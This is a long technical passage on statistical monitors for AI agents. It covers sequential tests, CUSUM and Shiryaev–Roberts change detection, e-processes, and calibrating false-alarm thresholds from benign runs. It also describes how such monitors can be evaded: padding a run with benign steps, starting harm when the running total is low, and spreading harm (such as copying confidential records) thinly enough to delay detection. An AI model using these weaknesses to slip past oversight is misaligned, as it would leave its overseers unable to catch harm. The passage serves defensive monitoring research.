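Accepting all of these runs as benign would lower the detection rate from about 93% to 87%. Flagging them all would raise the false-positive rate to about 0.7%, seven times the permitted 0.1%. A developer can instead set a separate threshold for the final step, chosen so that its false positives fit within the small part of the 0.1% that the boundaries leave unused.

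### When the harm starts late

The lower boundary creates a more serious problem, because an SPRT stops testing a run once it has accepted it as benign. That makes sense for a batch of factory parts but not for an agent that is still working. The SPRT takes 18 to 21 steps on average to accept a benign run, but in the phishing run the agent first commits to something harmful at message 25. In the example, if harm starts at step 51 of a 100-step run, the test will already have accepted about 93% of such runs.

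The obvious fix is to drop the lower boundary and keep watching. The monitor then raises an alarm if the likelihood ratio ever reaches 1/α (1,000 in the example, or 6.91 on the log scale). If the agent is behaving benignly, the probability of a false alarm is at most α, however long the run lasts. This is because the likelihood ratio is the simplest case of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under benign behaviour is at most 1 whenever the monitor stops.

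But benign steps still lower the sum. After 50 of them it averages −6.25, so if harm starts at step 51, the sum must climb back to zero and then rise another 6.91 to raise an alarm. At 0.125 per step, this takes about 105 harmful steps, and only 50 remain. An attacker could exploit this by having the agent do a long stretch of ordinary work first.

Harm that begins at an unknown point in a run calls for *change detection*, which tests whether the scores have changed since some earlier step, rather than whether the run is harmful from start to finish.

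### Page's cumulative sum

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) detector in 1954 for industrial quality control. At the time, inspectors commonly used the Shewhart chart, which amounts to the maximum rule and is likewise poor at detecting small, lasting shifts. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* notes that Page's paper contained neither the modern likelihood-ratio interpretation nor a proof that the method was optimal.

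In its modern form, CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *Z*ₙ), with *W*₀ = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when *W*ₙ reaches a threshold *h*. The table uses eight invented scores, with a shift of 0.5 beginning at step 4.

| Step | Score | Log-likelihood ratio | Plain sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
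| 2 | −1.2 | −0.725 | −0.650 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.275 | −0.925 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.275 | −0.650 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.525 | −0.125 | 0.800 |
| 6 | −0.1 | −0.175 | −0.300 | 0.625 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.675 | 0.375 | 1.300 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.700 | 1.625 |

The low scores at steps 2 and 3 pull the plain sum down to −0.925, while the CUSUM goes back to zero and rises from there. At step 8, the plain sum is still 0.925 below the CUSUM. The CUSUM always equals the plain sum minus the lowest value the plain sum has reached so far, including its starting value of zero.

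Suppose a new SPRT, with only an upper boundary, starts at every step. The CUSUM is also the largest of these tests' sums, or zero if all of them are negative, so it uses the starting point that makes the evidence for harm look strongest. Computing it requires storing only one number, however long the stream is.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) simulates a change too small to see in a plot of the scores, a shift of only 0.1 standard deviations after step 500. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised an alarm 60 steps after the change, while a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at step 112. The run was lucky, since Siegmund's approximation gives an average delay of about 250 steps for a threshold of 2, and a false alarm about every 1,000 steps.

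### The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

CUSUM picks the single most suspicious starting point. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* statistic instead adds together the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points:

*R*ₙ = (1 + *R*ₙ₋₁) e^*Z*ₙ, with *R*₀ = 0.

The 1 represents the possibility that harm starts at the current step. For the eight scores in the table, *R* takes the values 1.1, 1.0, 1.5, 3.3, 7.3, 7.0, 15.7 and 23.1. Under benign behaviour, the expected value of *R* after *n* steps is *n*. A threshold of γ therefore gives an average run length of at least γ, so a developer who wants at most one false alarm per million steps can set the threshold at a million.

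Shiryaev derived the method for continuous processes in 1961 and Roberts for separate observations in 1966, according to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009). It is related to Shiryaev's Bayesian rule, which assumes that a change has a fixed probability at each step and raises an alarm when the updated probability that it has already happened is high enough. If the assumption is right, that rule has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that letting the assumed probability per step go to zero in this rule gives the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic.

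Bartroff and Tartakovsky report a numerical comparison in which CUSUM reacted faster to changes early in the stream and Shiryaev–Roberts reacted faster to late ones. This favours CUSUM for a monitor that starts from zero on each short trajectory, and Shiryaev–Roberts for one that follows a whole deployment for months.

### Lorden's criterion and Moustakides's theorem

Among rules with an average run length of at least γ, none has the shortest delay for every possible starting point of harm, because a rule can always shorten the delay for one starting point by lengthening it for another.

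Lorden proposed in 1971 to judge each rule by its worst-case delay, which is the largest expected delay over all possible starting points and all possible sequences of scores before them. A good rule makes this delay as small as possible while keeping its average run length at least γ.

The scores before the harm will rarely be the worst possible ones, but *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) shows that this criterion arises naturally when the harm's starting point may depend on the scores so far in an unknown way. For example, an attacker who can watch the monitor's output may start when the running total is lowest. Against CUSUM, the attacker can do no better than to start when the total is zero, so the worst-case delay is the same as for harm that starts at the first step. Against the plain sum, the worst-case delay has no limit, because a long enough benign stretch can create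 a deficit of any size.

Lorden showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the smallest possible as false alarms become very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that for every γ, the CUSUM whose average run length is γ has exactly the smallest worst-case delay of all rules with an average run length of at least γ. Like the SPRT theorem, this result assumes that the scores are independent and that both distributions are known exactly. It also assumes that the harm continues once it begins.

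A milder criterion takes the worst starting point for the change but averages over the scores before it. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) derives a rule that is almost optimal under this criterion, using a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic that starts from a random value instead of zero. The ratio of CUSUM's delay to the best possible delay under this criterion also approaches one as false alarms become rarer.

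### How long detection takes

The best possible delay depends on how quickly evidence accumulates during harm. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures this speed. It is the average log-likelihood ratio of a score when harm is present:

*D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀) = ∫ *f*₁(*x*) log(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)) d*x*.

It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and for normal scores with a shift of μ it equals μ²/2, which is 0.125 in the example.

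Lorden's argument for the delay uses the view of CUSUM as a series of one-sided SPRTs. With a threshold of log γ, each of these tests has a probability of at most 1/γ of ever raising a false alarm. He proved that starting a new one at every step then gives an average run length of at least γ. When harm begins, the test that starts at that moment gains *D* per step on average, so it takes roughly log γ / *D* steps to reach the threshold. He also proved that no rule can do better in the limit, which gives the first-order formula

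delay ≈ log(average run length) / *D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀).

Allowing one false alarm per million steps gives a log γ of 13.8 and a delay of about 110 steps. Allowing one per 100,000 steps shortens the delay to about 92 steps. In the example deployment, these rates mean one and ten false alarms a day, respectively.

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds only 18 steps of delay at this shift. Halving the shift to 0.25 quadruples the delay, to about 440 steps for an average of one false alarm per million steps. The formula assumes a fixed shift, so it doesn't cover shifts that shrink as the limit on false alarms tightens.

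"First-order" means that the formula leaves out a constant, which matters in an example this small. Siegmund's approximation gives about 25 fewer steps in both cases, 86 instead of 110 and 67 instead of 92. Part of the difference arises because a threshold of log γ, which is 13.8 here, is stricter than necessary. At that threshold, CUSUM would average one false alarm in about 14 million steps, and a threshold of about 11.2 is enough for one in a million. Developers can find the right threshold by simulation if they know the benign distribution.

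An average run length should also not be read as a probability, as TU Berlin warns. If the average is 100,000 steps, a CUSUM that starts each run at zero has about a 0.05% chance of a false alarm in a 100-step run. This is half the 0.1% you would get by dividing 100 by 100,000, because the total takes time to build up.

### Harm that starts half-way

The comparison below again uses runs of 100 steps and sets each rule's threshold so that 0.1% of benign runs raise an alarm. Harm adds 0.5 to each score, either throughout the run or from step 51 on. The SPRT has only an upper boundary, and the figures for the SPRT and CUSUM are approximate.

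| Rule | Harm in all 100 steps | Harm from step 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole run | 97% | 28% |
| SPRT | 92% | 11% |
| CUSUM | 90% | 45% |
| Mean of steps 51 to 100 | 67% | 67% |

If the harm starts halfway through the run, the shift in the standardised mean falls from 5 to 2.5, below the threshold of 3.09. The SPRT does even worse because its sum must first recover from the deficit of the first 50 steps. CUSUM catches more of these runs than either test, but does modestly worse when the harm covers the whole run.

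The last row shows how much of the difficulty remains even when the starting point is known. A developer who knew that harm could start only at step 51 would average the last 50 scores, which is the best possible test in that case. This test would still miss a third of the harmful runs, because 50 weak steps contain too little evidence for such a strict false-positive rate. CUSUM's 45% is therefore better than it looks. At its threshold of about 8.2 in this comparison, its average delay is 62 steps, which is longer than the harm itself, so it catches the runs in which the evidence builds up faster than average.

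Like the mean, CUSUM is poor at detecting concentrated harm. A single score of 6 adds 2.9 to the total, far less than the threshold, and the benign steps that follow bring the total back down. If CUSUM were tuned to detect a shift of 6, it would behave almost like the maximum rule and catch that step. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what size of shift to look for.

### Designing for the wrong shift

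Suppose CUSUM uses the log-likelihood ratio for a shift of δ but the real shift is μ. During harm, its total then changes by δ(μ − δ/2) per step on average. If μ is less than half the design shift δ, this average change is negative, and the total tends to fall even during harm. The table gives approximate average delays for an average run length of a million steps.

| Design shift | Delay if the real shift is 0.5 | Delay if the real shift is 2 |
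|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 107 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 13 |
| 1 | 172 | 9 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 7 |

Designing a CUSUM for too large a shift delays detection much more than designing it for too small a shift. A detector designed for a shift of 2 needs about 2,800 steps to find a shift of 0.5, while one designed for 0.5 finds a shift of 2 only six steps later than the ideal detector. A developer who can run only one CUSUM should therefore design it for the smallest shift that would matter.

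### Searching over shift sizes

A *generalised likelihood ratio* removes the need to choose. At each step, it uses the shift size and starting point that together make the scores most probable. For normal scores with an unknown upward shift, the result is the largest value, over all starting points with a positive sum, of

(sum of the scores since the start)² / (2 × number of steps since the start).

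This is half the square of the standardised window sum, so over a whole run the detector is equivalent to the scan with one threshold for all windows.

For any fixed shift, the generalised version has the same first-order delay as a CUSUM designed for that shift, even though the developer doesn't know the shift. In finite examples, the wider search requires a higher threshold. If the smallest shift of interest is 0.25 in either direction, Lorden's bound on false alarms guarantees an average run length of a million steps with a threshold of about 20.3, compared with 13.8 for a single known shift. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe this bound as usually too pessimistic, so the increase actually needed is smaller.

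As Xie and colleagues explain, the generalised statistic generally has no simple recursion like CUSUM's, so the monitor has to compare all past starting points again at every step. The computation is trivial for 100 steps but a burden for a stream that lasts for months. The usual solution is to consider only starting points within a recent window.

Lorden and Pollak developed an alternative in the 2000s that needs less computation. It estimates the shift from earlier scores and uses that estimate to weigh the current score. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the estimate never depends on the score it weighs.

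*Mixtures* take a weighted average of the likelihood ratios for different shift sizes instead of the largest. If the shift size θ has weight *w*(θ), the mixture for scores since step *k* is

∫ *w*(θ) exp(θ*x*ₖ − θ²/2) ⋯ exp(θ*x*ₙ − θ²/2) dθ.

An average of likelihood ratios is also a likelihood ratio, so the false-alarm guarantees still hold. If a shift size has weight 1/5, the average is at least a fifth of the likelihood ratio for that shift, so its logarithm is lower by at most log 5, or about 1.6. For a shift of 0.5, a gap of 1.6 delays the alarm by about 13 steps.

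A developer can get much the same result by running five ordinary CUSUMs side by side, with design shifts of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Each gets a fifth of the permitted false-alarm rate, which again raises the threshold by 1.6. At a shift of 0.5 the delay rises from 86 to about 99 steps, and at a shift of 2 it rises by less than one step. Each detector still uses its simple recursion, so the set stores only five numbers.

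### Scores that depend on one another

All of these delays and thresholds depend on the scores being independent, and CUSUM is sensitive to violations of this assumption. Suppose that each benign score has a correlation of 0.2 with the one before it, 0.04 with the one before that, and so on. The variance of sums over long stretches is then about 1.5 times what it would be with independent scores. A CUSUM that should average a million steps between false alarms would instead average roughly 30,000, so the example deployment would have more than 30 false alarms a day instead of one.

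In principle, the remedy is to replace each log-likelihood ratio with a conditional one, which compares how probable the score is under harm and under benign behaviour, given all the scores before it. Wald's bounds on the error rates still hold because they don't depend on independence. The optimality theorem no longer applies because, as Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, Wald and Wolfowitz's argument requires the steps in the sum to be independent and have the same distribution.

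The statistician Tze Leung Lai proved in 1981 that the SPRT is still optimal in the limit of very small error rates, provided that the average evidence per step converges quickly enough to a fixed value. In 1998 he proved a similar result for CUSUM, in which that fixed value replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the delay formula.

Lai also proposed controlling the probability of a false alarm in any stretch of *m* steps, instead of the average run length. A CUSUM that considers only starting points in a window of about *m* steps keeps this probability at or below α if its threshold is log(2*m*/α). For stretches of 100 steps and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is 12.2. That is 4 more than the example's CUSUM needed with independent scores, and it delays detection by about 32 steps at a shift of 0.5. However, the guarantee holds for dependent scores and for every stretch of a long deployment,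 not only the first 100 steps.

For AI agents, the developer doesn't know these conditional distributions. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitoring deployed models is a natural use of change detection, but stresses that users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops and model updates alter behaviour. The scores therefore depend on their history and may not become stable after a change, so Lai's conditions could fail. The developer would also have to estimate how benign scores depend on the task and the preceding steps, and any error in that estimate accumulates in the running total just as real evidence does.

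## Theory: controlling false alarms when the score distribution is unknown

Most of the thresholds so far assume that benign scores are independent and normally distributed, with a constant mean. Real step scores violate all three assumptions, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% leaves little room for error. A developer can instead set the threshold from recorded benign runs, or use a statistic whose false-alarm guarantee depends only on averages.

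### How the formulas fail

Suppose that each benign score has a correlation of 0.5 with the score before it, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. Each score taken alone still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but high scores now come in stretches and cancel out less in the sum. If the correlation between neighbouring scores (the first-order autocorrelation) is ρ, the variance of the standardised mean in a long run is about

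(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ),

which is 3 when ρ is 0.5. The standard deviation is then 1.73 instead of 1, so the mean test's threshold of 3.09 lies only 1.78 standard deviations above the benign average. About 3.7% of benign runs cross it, and the example deployment falsely flags some 370 runs a day instead of ten.

A developer who knew ρ could restore the 0.1% false-alarm rate by raising the threshold to 5.35 (3.09 × 1.73), but the detection rate for spread harm would fall from 97% to about 42%. A hundred scores with this correlation contain roughly as much information about their mean as 33 independent ones, and no other weighting of the scores does much better.

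The strength of the correlation depends on what the score measures. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) compares the correlation between neighbouring turns for several measures of conversations with language models. It was only 0.057 for the change in a turn's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content) since the previous turn, but approached 1 for cumulative scores and 20-turn rolling averages. Even a correlation of 0.057 would nearly double the mean test's false-positive rate, to 0.18%. The correlation for a judge that rereads the whole history at every step is probably somewhere in between, because the judge sees an odd early action again at each later step. Activation probes are likely to have the same problem. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measures correlations over time in the activations of models trained on an artificial grammar, and attributes them to hidden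 variables that persist.

Scores may also drift as the context grows, though the evidence is indirect. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a confidence score built from a response's tokens was lower for longer responses in all five models, with correlations from −0.23 to −0.42. Even a small drift in suspicion scores would cause more false alarms. If the benign average rose gradually from 0 at the first step to 0.2 at the hundredth, the standardised mean would rise by 1 and its false-positive rate would reach 1.8%.

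The maximum rule remains valid when step scores are correlated, but it depends heavily on the tail of their distribution. Its threshold of 4.26 assumes that a benign step scores higher only once in 100,000 times. The logistic distribution is also bell-shaped but has somewhat heavier tails. If benign scores followed it, with the same mean and standard deviation, 4.3% of benign runs would raise an alarm.

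### Calibrating on whole runs

The first remedy sets the threshold from data, without a formula. The developer collects benign runs, called a *calibration set*, applies the aggregation rule to each one, and records the highest value that the statistic reaches. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest value crosses the threshold, so the false-positive rate is the share of benign runs whose highest value is above the threshold. A high quantile of the recorded values is therefore a natural threshold. The same procedure works for a CUSUM, a moving average or any other statistic.

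Correlation within a run does not invalidate this method, because each run contributes a single number that already reflects any correlation, drift or unusual tails in its scores. The method does assume that runs are independent of one another and that new runs come from the same distribution as old ones. A new type of task, a longer context window, a model update or a gradual change in benign behaviour can break the second assumption.

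The required number of runs follows from a short argument, which Sadhuka and colleagues use in a more general form. Take the strictest available threshold, the highest value in the whole calibration set. It is too low only if all *n* runs happened to stay below the level that a share α of benign runs exceeds. Each run does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of this bad luck is (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping it at or below δ requires

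*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and *n* is close to 3/α.

| Permitted false-positive rate | Benign runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 |

With fewer runs than this, Sadhuka and colleagues' procedure returns an infinite threshold, so it never raises an alarm. The example deployment produces 3,000 runs in under eight hours, but it would take 300 days to produce 3 million, and the agent and its tasks would probably change in that time.

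Conformal prediction, a family of methods that set limits from ranked calibration scores, needs fewer runs but gives a weaker guarantee: the error rate is right on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. For a rate of 0.1%, 999 runs are enough. But a developer has only one calibration set, and Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, point out that the true error rate varies from one set to the next. With 999 runs and the highest score as the threshold, the true rate exceeds 0.1% for 37% of calibration sets.

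The 95% guarantee usually makes the threshold stricter than necessary. With 2,995 runs, the actual false-positive rate is typically about 0.023%, and in the correlated example this lowers the mean test's detection of spread harm from 42% to about 27%. A full day's 10,000 runs allow a less strict threshold. The developer can use the fifth-highest value at the same confidence, which raises the typical false-positive rate to about 0.05%.

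The calibration runs also have to be benign. One harmful run with a very high score would raise the threshold and hide later harm of the same kind. Only the highest-scoring runs affect the threshold, so if nearly all the runs are benign, reviewers can audit from the highest score down until they have found as many benign runs as the rule requires. This may take only a handful of audits.

False alarm rates can also differ widely between tasks even when the overall rate is 0.1%. If a tenth of the tasks had a rate of 1% and the rest had no false alarms, the overall rate would still be 0.1%. A developer who wants the guarantee for each type of task needs about 3,000 benign runs of each type.

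### Extending the tail

When 3 million runs are out of reach, a developer can fit a curve to the highest calibration values and extend it. Extreme value theory provides a standard curve, the *generalised Pareto distribution*. If *S* is the highest value in a benign run and *u* is a fairly high level, then for *y* above *u*,

P(*S* > *y*) ≈ P(*S* > *u*) × (1 + ξ(*y* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how far the values above *u* spread, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. A positive ξ means a heavy tail and a negative one means that scores have an upper limit. At zero the tail is exponential. Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted rate α and solving for *y* gives the threshold

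*u* + (σ/ξ) × ((P(*S* > *u*)/α)^ξ − 1).

If the developer has 3,000 benign runs and sets *u* at the 95th percentile, 150 runs are left for the fit. The standard error of ξ is then about 0.08, so 150 runs are hardly enough to distinguish the three shapes in the table.

| Shape ξ | Threshold for 0.1% | Threshold for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | *u* + 3.2σ | *u* + 6.6σ |
| 0 | *u* + 3.9σ | *u* + 10.8σ |
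| 0.1 | *u* + 4.8σ | *u* + 19.5σ |

The three thresholds are fairly close at a rate of 0.1%, which is still high enough to check against the data, but at one in a million the highest is about three times as far above *u* as the lowest.

Pasche and colleagues simulated this problem with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration scores and error rates from 0.1% down to one in 100,000. The fitted threshold was often too low at the strictest rates and in small samples. They therefore recommend using the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold and reserving half of the permitted error rate for the chance that the interval is wrong. The most cautious version of the interval met the target in nearly every scenario, but in the hardest one, with only 50 scores above *u*, its numerical fitting failed in 85% of repetitions. The method also met its targets on daily flow records of the river Aare in Bern.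 At the strictest level, however, only 1.4 exceedances would be expected in the 38 test years even with a perfect forecast, so this test could hardly have exposed a moderate error.

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) explains that some uncertainty is unavoidable because there is no information where there are no data, so any guarantee there needs extra assumptions. The assumption here is that the tail keeps its shape beyond the highest observed value. Most textbook distributions satisfy it if the threshold *u* is high enough, but a higher *u* leaves fewer runs for the fit. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) describes a further trade-off between fitting the available data well and extrapolating well beyond them.

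Benign runs can violate the assumption. Suppose that one benign run in 100,000 is an authorised security exercise, which any monitor would score very high. A calibration set of 3,000 runs has only a 3% chance of containing one, and its score can't be predicted from the other runs. A threshold meant to produce one false alarm per million runs could then produce at least ten per million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates in a similar way from an evaluation set to much larger deployments, and suggests modelling whether the evaluation set captures the tail at all as one direction for further work.

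### Betting against benign behaviour

The second remedy needs no calibration set if the developer can put a limit on how high benign scores are on average. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain it as a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each step, stakes all of it on a bet that pays more if the next score is high. The bet multiplies the money by a factor *B*, which is never negative and whose expected value, given all earlier scores, is at most 1 if the agent is behaving benignly. After *t* steps the gambler has

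*M*ₜ = *B*₁ × *B*₂ × … × *B*ₜ.

In a benign run, no betting strategy makes money on average. A large total is therefore evidence against benign behaviour. When the developer knows the score distributions for both benign and harmful runs, the likelihood ratio is the factor that makes the total grow fastest in a harmful run.

Formally, an e-process is a nonnegative running total *E* whose expected value is at most 1 at every *stopping time*, under every benign distribution that the developer considers possible. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far. The gambler's money is an e-process if the bets are fair or unfavourable under all of those distributions. If no single series of bets meets this condition, the developer can bet separately against each distribution and report the smallest total.

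*Ville's inequality*, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 for fair bets and later authors extended to e-processes, turns this property into an alarm threshold:

P(*E* ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α in a benign run.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let the monitor stop when *E* first reaches 1/α, or at step *n* if that has not happened yet. This rule uses only past scores, so the expected value of *E* when the monitor stops is at most 1. Runs that reached the threshold contribute at least 1/α each to that expectation, and the other runs contribute at least zero. Therefore

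(1/α) × P(*E* reaches 1/α by step *n*) ≤ 1,

and the probability is at most α. This is true for every *n*, so it is true however long the run lasts.

Any e-process can therefore use the same threshold as the likelihood ratio, which is 1,000 for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the inequality is loose mainly because of overshoot, which statisticians often treat as a minor effect. It is looser for short runs, because the e-process has less time to reach the threshold.

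Validity at any stopping time matters because operators watch runs as they happen. They may stop a run when a score looks odd, extend it when the user adds a request, or check the total after every action, and the 0.1% limit still holds. Ordinary tests lack this guarantee. Applying the mean test's threshold of 3.09 after every step of a 100-step run, instead of once at the end, would raise the false-positive rate to about 1.4%, even with independent normal scores.

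### Bets without a known distribution

Suppose that a probe gives scores between 0 and 1, and that the next benign score averages at most 0.2 whatever has happened earlier in the run. The developer can use the factor

*B* = 1 + λ(*x* − 0.2),

where *x* is the score and λ lies between 0 and 5. Its expected value in a benign run is at most 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. With λ = 2, a score of 0.2 leaves the total unchanged, a score of 0 multiplies it by 0.6, and a score of 1 multiplies it by 2.6. If harm pushed every score to 0.4, the total would grow by 40% per step and pass 1,000 after 21 steps. Setting λ to its limit of 5 would be a mistake, because a single score of 0 would then wipe out the total for good.

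The words "whatever has happened earlier" are essential. In the correlated example, benign scores average 0 overall, but after a score of 2 the next one averages 1. If the developer multiplies the likelihood ratios for spread harm as if the scores were independent, the logarithm of the product still falls by 0.125 per step on average, but its long-run variance is three times as large as under independence. The chance that it ever reaches 6.91, the logarithm of 1,000, is then roughly e^(−6.91/3), or 10%, instead of the intended 0.1%.

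One solution is to bet only on the part of each score that the past doesn't predict, which here is the score minus half of the previous one. This makes the 0.1% limit valid again. But spread harm raises that difference by only 0.25, so each step provides a third as much evidence as before. Reaching the threshold takes about 166 steps on average, compared with 55 for independent scores, so in many 100-step runs the alarm would come too late. The developer also has to know the correlation.

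Calibration can control false alarms even when the score distribution is unknown. The running total doesn't have to be an exact e-process if its threshold is set from whole benign runs instead of Ville's inequality. E-valuator, a system for agents by Sadhuka and colleagues, combines a running total with calibration in this way.

A developer can also average several e-processes, such as one from a judge and one from a probe. As long as the developer fixes the weights before seeing the data, the average is still an e-process, however closely the two monitors' scores are related.

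### E-detectors for long streams

An e-process that starts at the first step has the same weakness as the one-sided SPRT: a long benign stretch shrinks the total, and later harm must first make up the loss. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, start a new e-process at every step and add up the totals. If *L*ₙ is the factor for step *n*, such as the *B* of the probe example, the sum follows

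*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1), with *M*₀ = 0.

This sum has the same form as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, but the factor doesn't have to be a likelihood ratio. Taking the largest total instead of the sum gives a version of CUSUM.

Both are *e-detectors*, which are nonnegative statistics whose expected value at any stopping time, under benign behaviour, is at most the expected number of steps up to that time:

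E[*M* at stopping] ≤ E[number of steps].

In betting terms, the gambler puts in one new unit at every step and can't expect to have more than the total put in. If the monitor raises an alarm when *M* reaches a threshold *b*, *M* is at least *b* at that moment, so the expected number of steps until a false alarm must be at least *b*. A threshold of a million guarantees an average run length of at least a million steps, without assuming independence or normality or relying on a large-sample approximation. The benign scores may even come from a different distribution at every step, as long as each distribution's average stays within the limit.

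Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' points difference in each basketball game. They assumed only that no game's difference exceeds 80 points and that the team's earlier average was at most −1. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

For a threshold *b* and independent, identically distributed scores after the change, they prove that the expected delay is at most

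log *b* / *g* + *v* / *g*² + 1,

where *g* and *v* are the mean and variance of log *L* during harm. With the example's likelihood ratios and a threshold of a million, the bound is 110.5 + 16 + 1, or about 128 steps. A CUSUM with an exactly tuned threshold needs 86, but tuning it requires the benign distribution. Without that knowledge, Shin and colleagues recommend the sum over the CUSUM version. At the same threshold the sum is never slower, and the guaranteed threshold can be far too strict for CUSUM.

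Uncertainty about benign behaviour lengthens the delay more. The best achievable *g* is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the harmful distribution and the *closest* benign one. If the benign mean could be anywhere up to 0.2, a harmful mean of 0.5 is only 0.3 above the closest benign mean. The evidence per step then falls from 0.125 to 0.045, and the leading term of the delay grows from about 110 steps to 307.

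### Ever, or how often

Ville's inequality limits the chance that a benign stream ever raises a false alarm. A minimum average run length limits how often false alarms occur, but a benign stream can still be certain to raise one eventually.

A rule can also have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at the first step with probability one half and otherwise waits 2 million steps has an average run length of about a million steps, but it would flag half of all benign trajectories. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors can't behave like this, because with a threshold of *b*, the chance of a false alarm within the first *t* steps is at most *t*/*b*.

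For standard detectors, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential when false alarms are rare, according to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*. The chance of a false alarm within *t* steps is therefore about 1 − e^(−*t*/average run length). *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) uses this formula for blood tests after a heart attack, where an average of 180 measurements until a false alarm means a 28% chance of one within the first 60.

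For a single trajectory, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is a better measure than the average run length. That chance is the false-positive rate, whereas the average run length isn't well defined when monitoring stops after a fixed number of steps, as *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) observes for short production runs. An e-detector can bound the false-positive rate if the developer chooses its threshold to do so. In a run of at most 100 steps, a threshold of 100,000 keeps the rate within 100/100,000, or 0.1%. This threshold is 100 times the one needed for an e-process that starts at the first step, which adds about 37 steps of delay if the log of the e-value grows by 0.125 per step. In return, benign steps early in the run can't build up a deficit.

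In an endless deployment, limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm slows the detection of late changes. To meet the limit, the gambler must divide a single unit among all possible starting points, so late ones get almost nothing. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives starting point *s* a share proportional to 1/(*s* (log(e*s*))²), which makes the delay grow with the logarithm of the time before the change. After a month of the example deployment, or 30 million steps, a detector with these shares and a 0.1% limit would need about 240 steps to detect spread harm. A detector with an average run length of a million steps would need 110, no matter when the harm began.

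Saha and Ramdas also find a more serious limitation for detectors that don't specify in advance which distributions are benign. Any stable pattern of scores could then be normal, including the pattern after the change, so limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm leaves some chance that the detector never detects the change.

Operators of a long deployment rarely need such a strict limit, because they can investigate a false alarm and restart the detector. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) notes that the average run length then equals the average distance between successive false alarms.

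## Theory: the limits set by slow harm, few audits and rare false alarms

An alarm is useful only once the scores contain enough evidence of harm, wherever the developer sets the threshold. If the harm is faint, collecting that evidence can take more steps than the run has, and the harm continues in the meantime.

### How long faint harm takes to detect

The calculation that gave 76 steps for a fixed-length test at a shift of 0.5 works for any shift μ. For 90% detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate,

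μ√*n* = 3.09 + 1.28, or *n* ≈ 19.1/μ².

| Shift in every score | Steps for 90% detection | Total harm, if each step does harm equal to its shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 1,900 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 191,000 | 1,900 |

Suppose an agent is copying confidential records, and copying a fifth as many per step raises the scores by a fifth as much. Detection then takes 25 times as many steps, and the agent has copied five times as many records by then.

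The last column depends heavily on how harm relates to suspicion. If harm grew with the square of the shift, the total harm before detection would be about 19 at every shift. If the agent did the same damage per step however innocent it looked, the total would grow as fast as the number of steps. The developer has to measure which of these relationships is closest to the truth for a particular monitor, because it can't be derived from theory.

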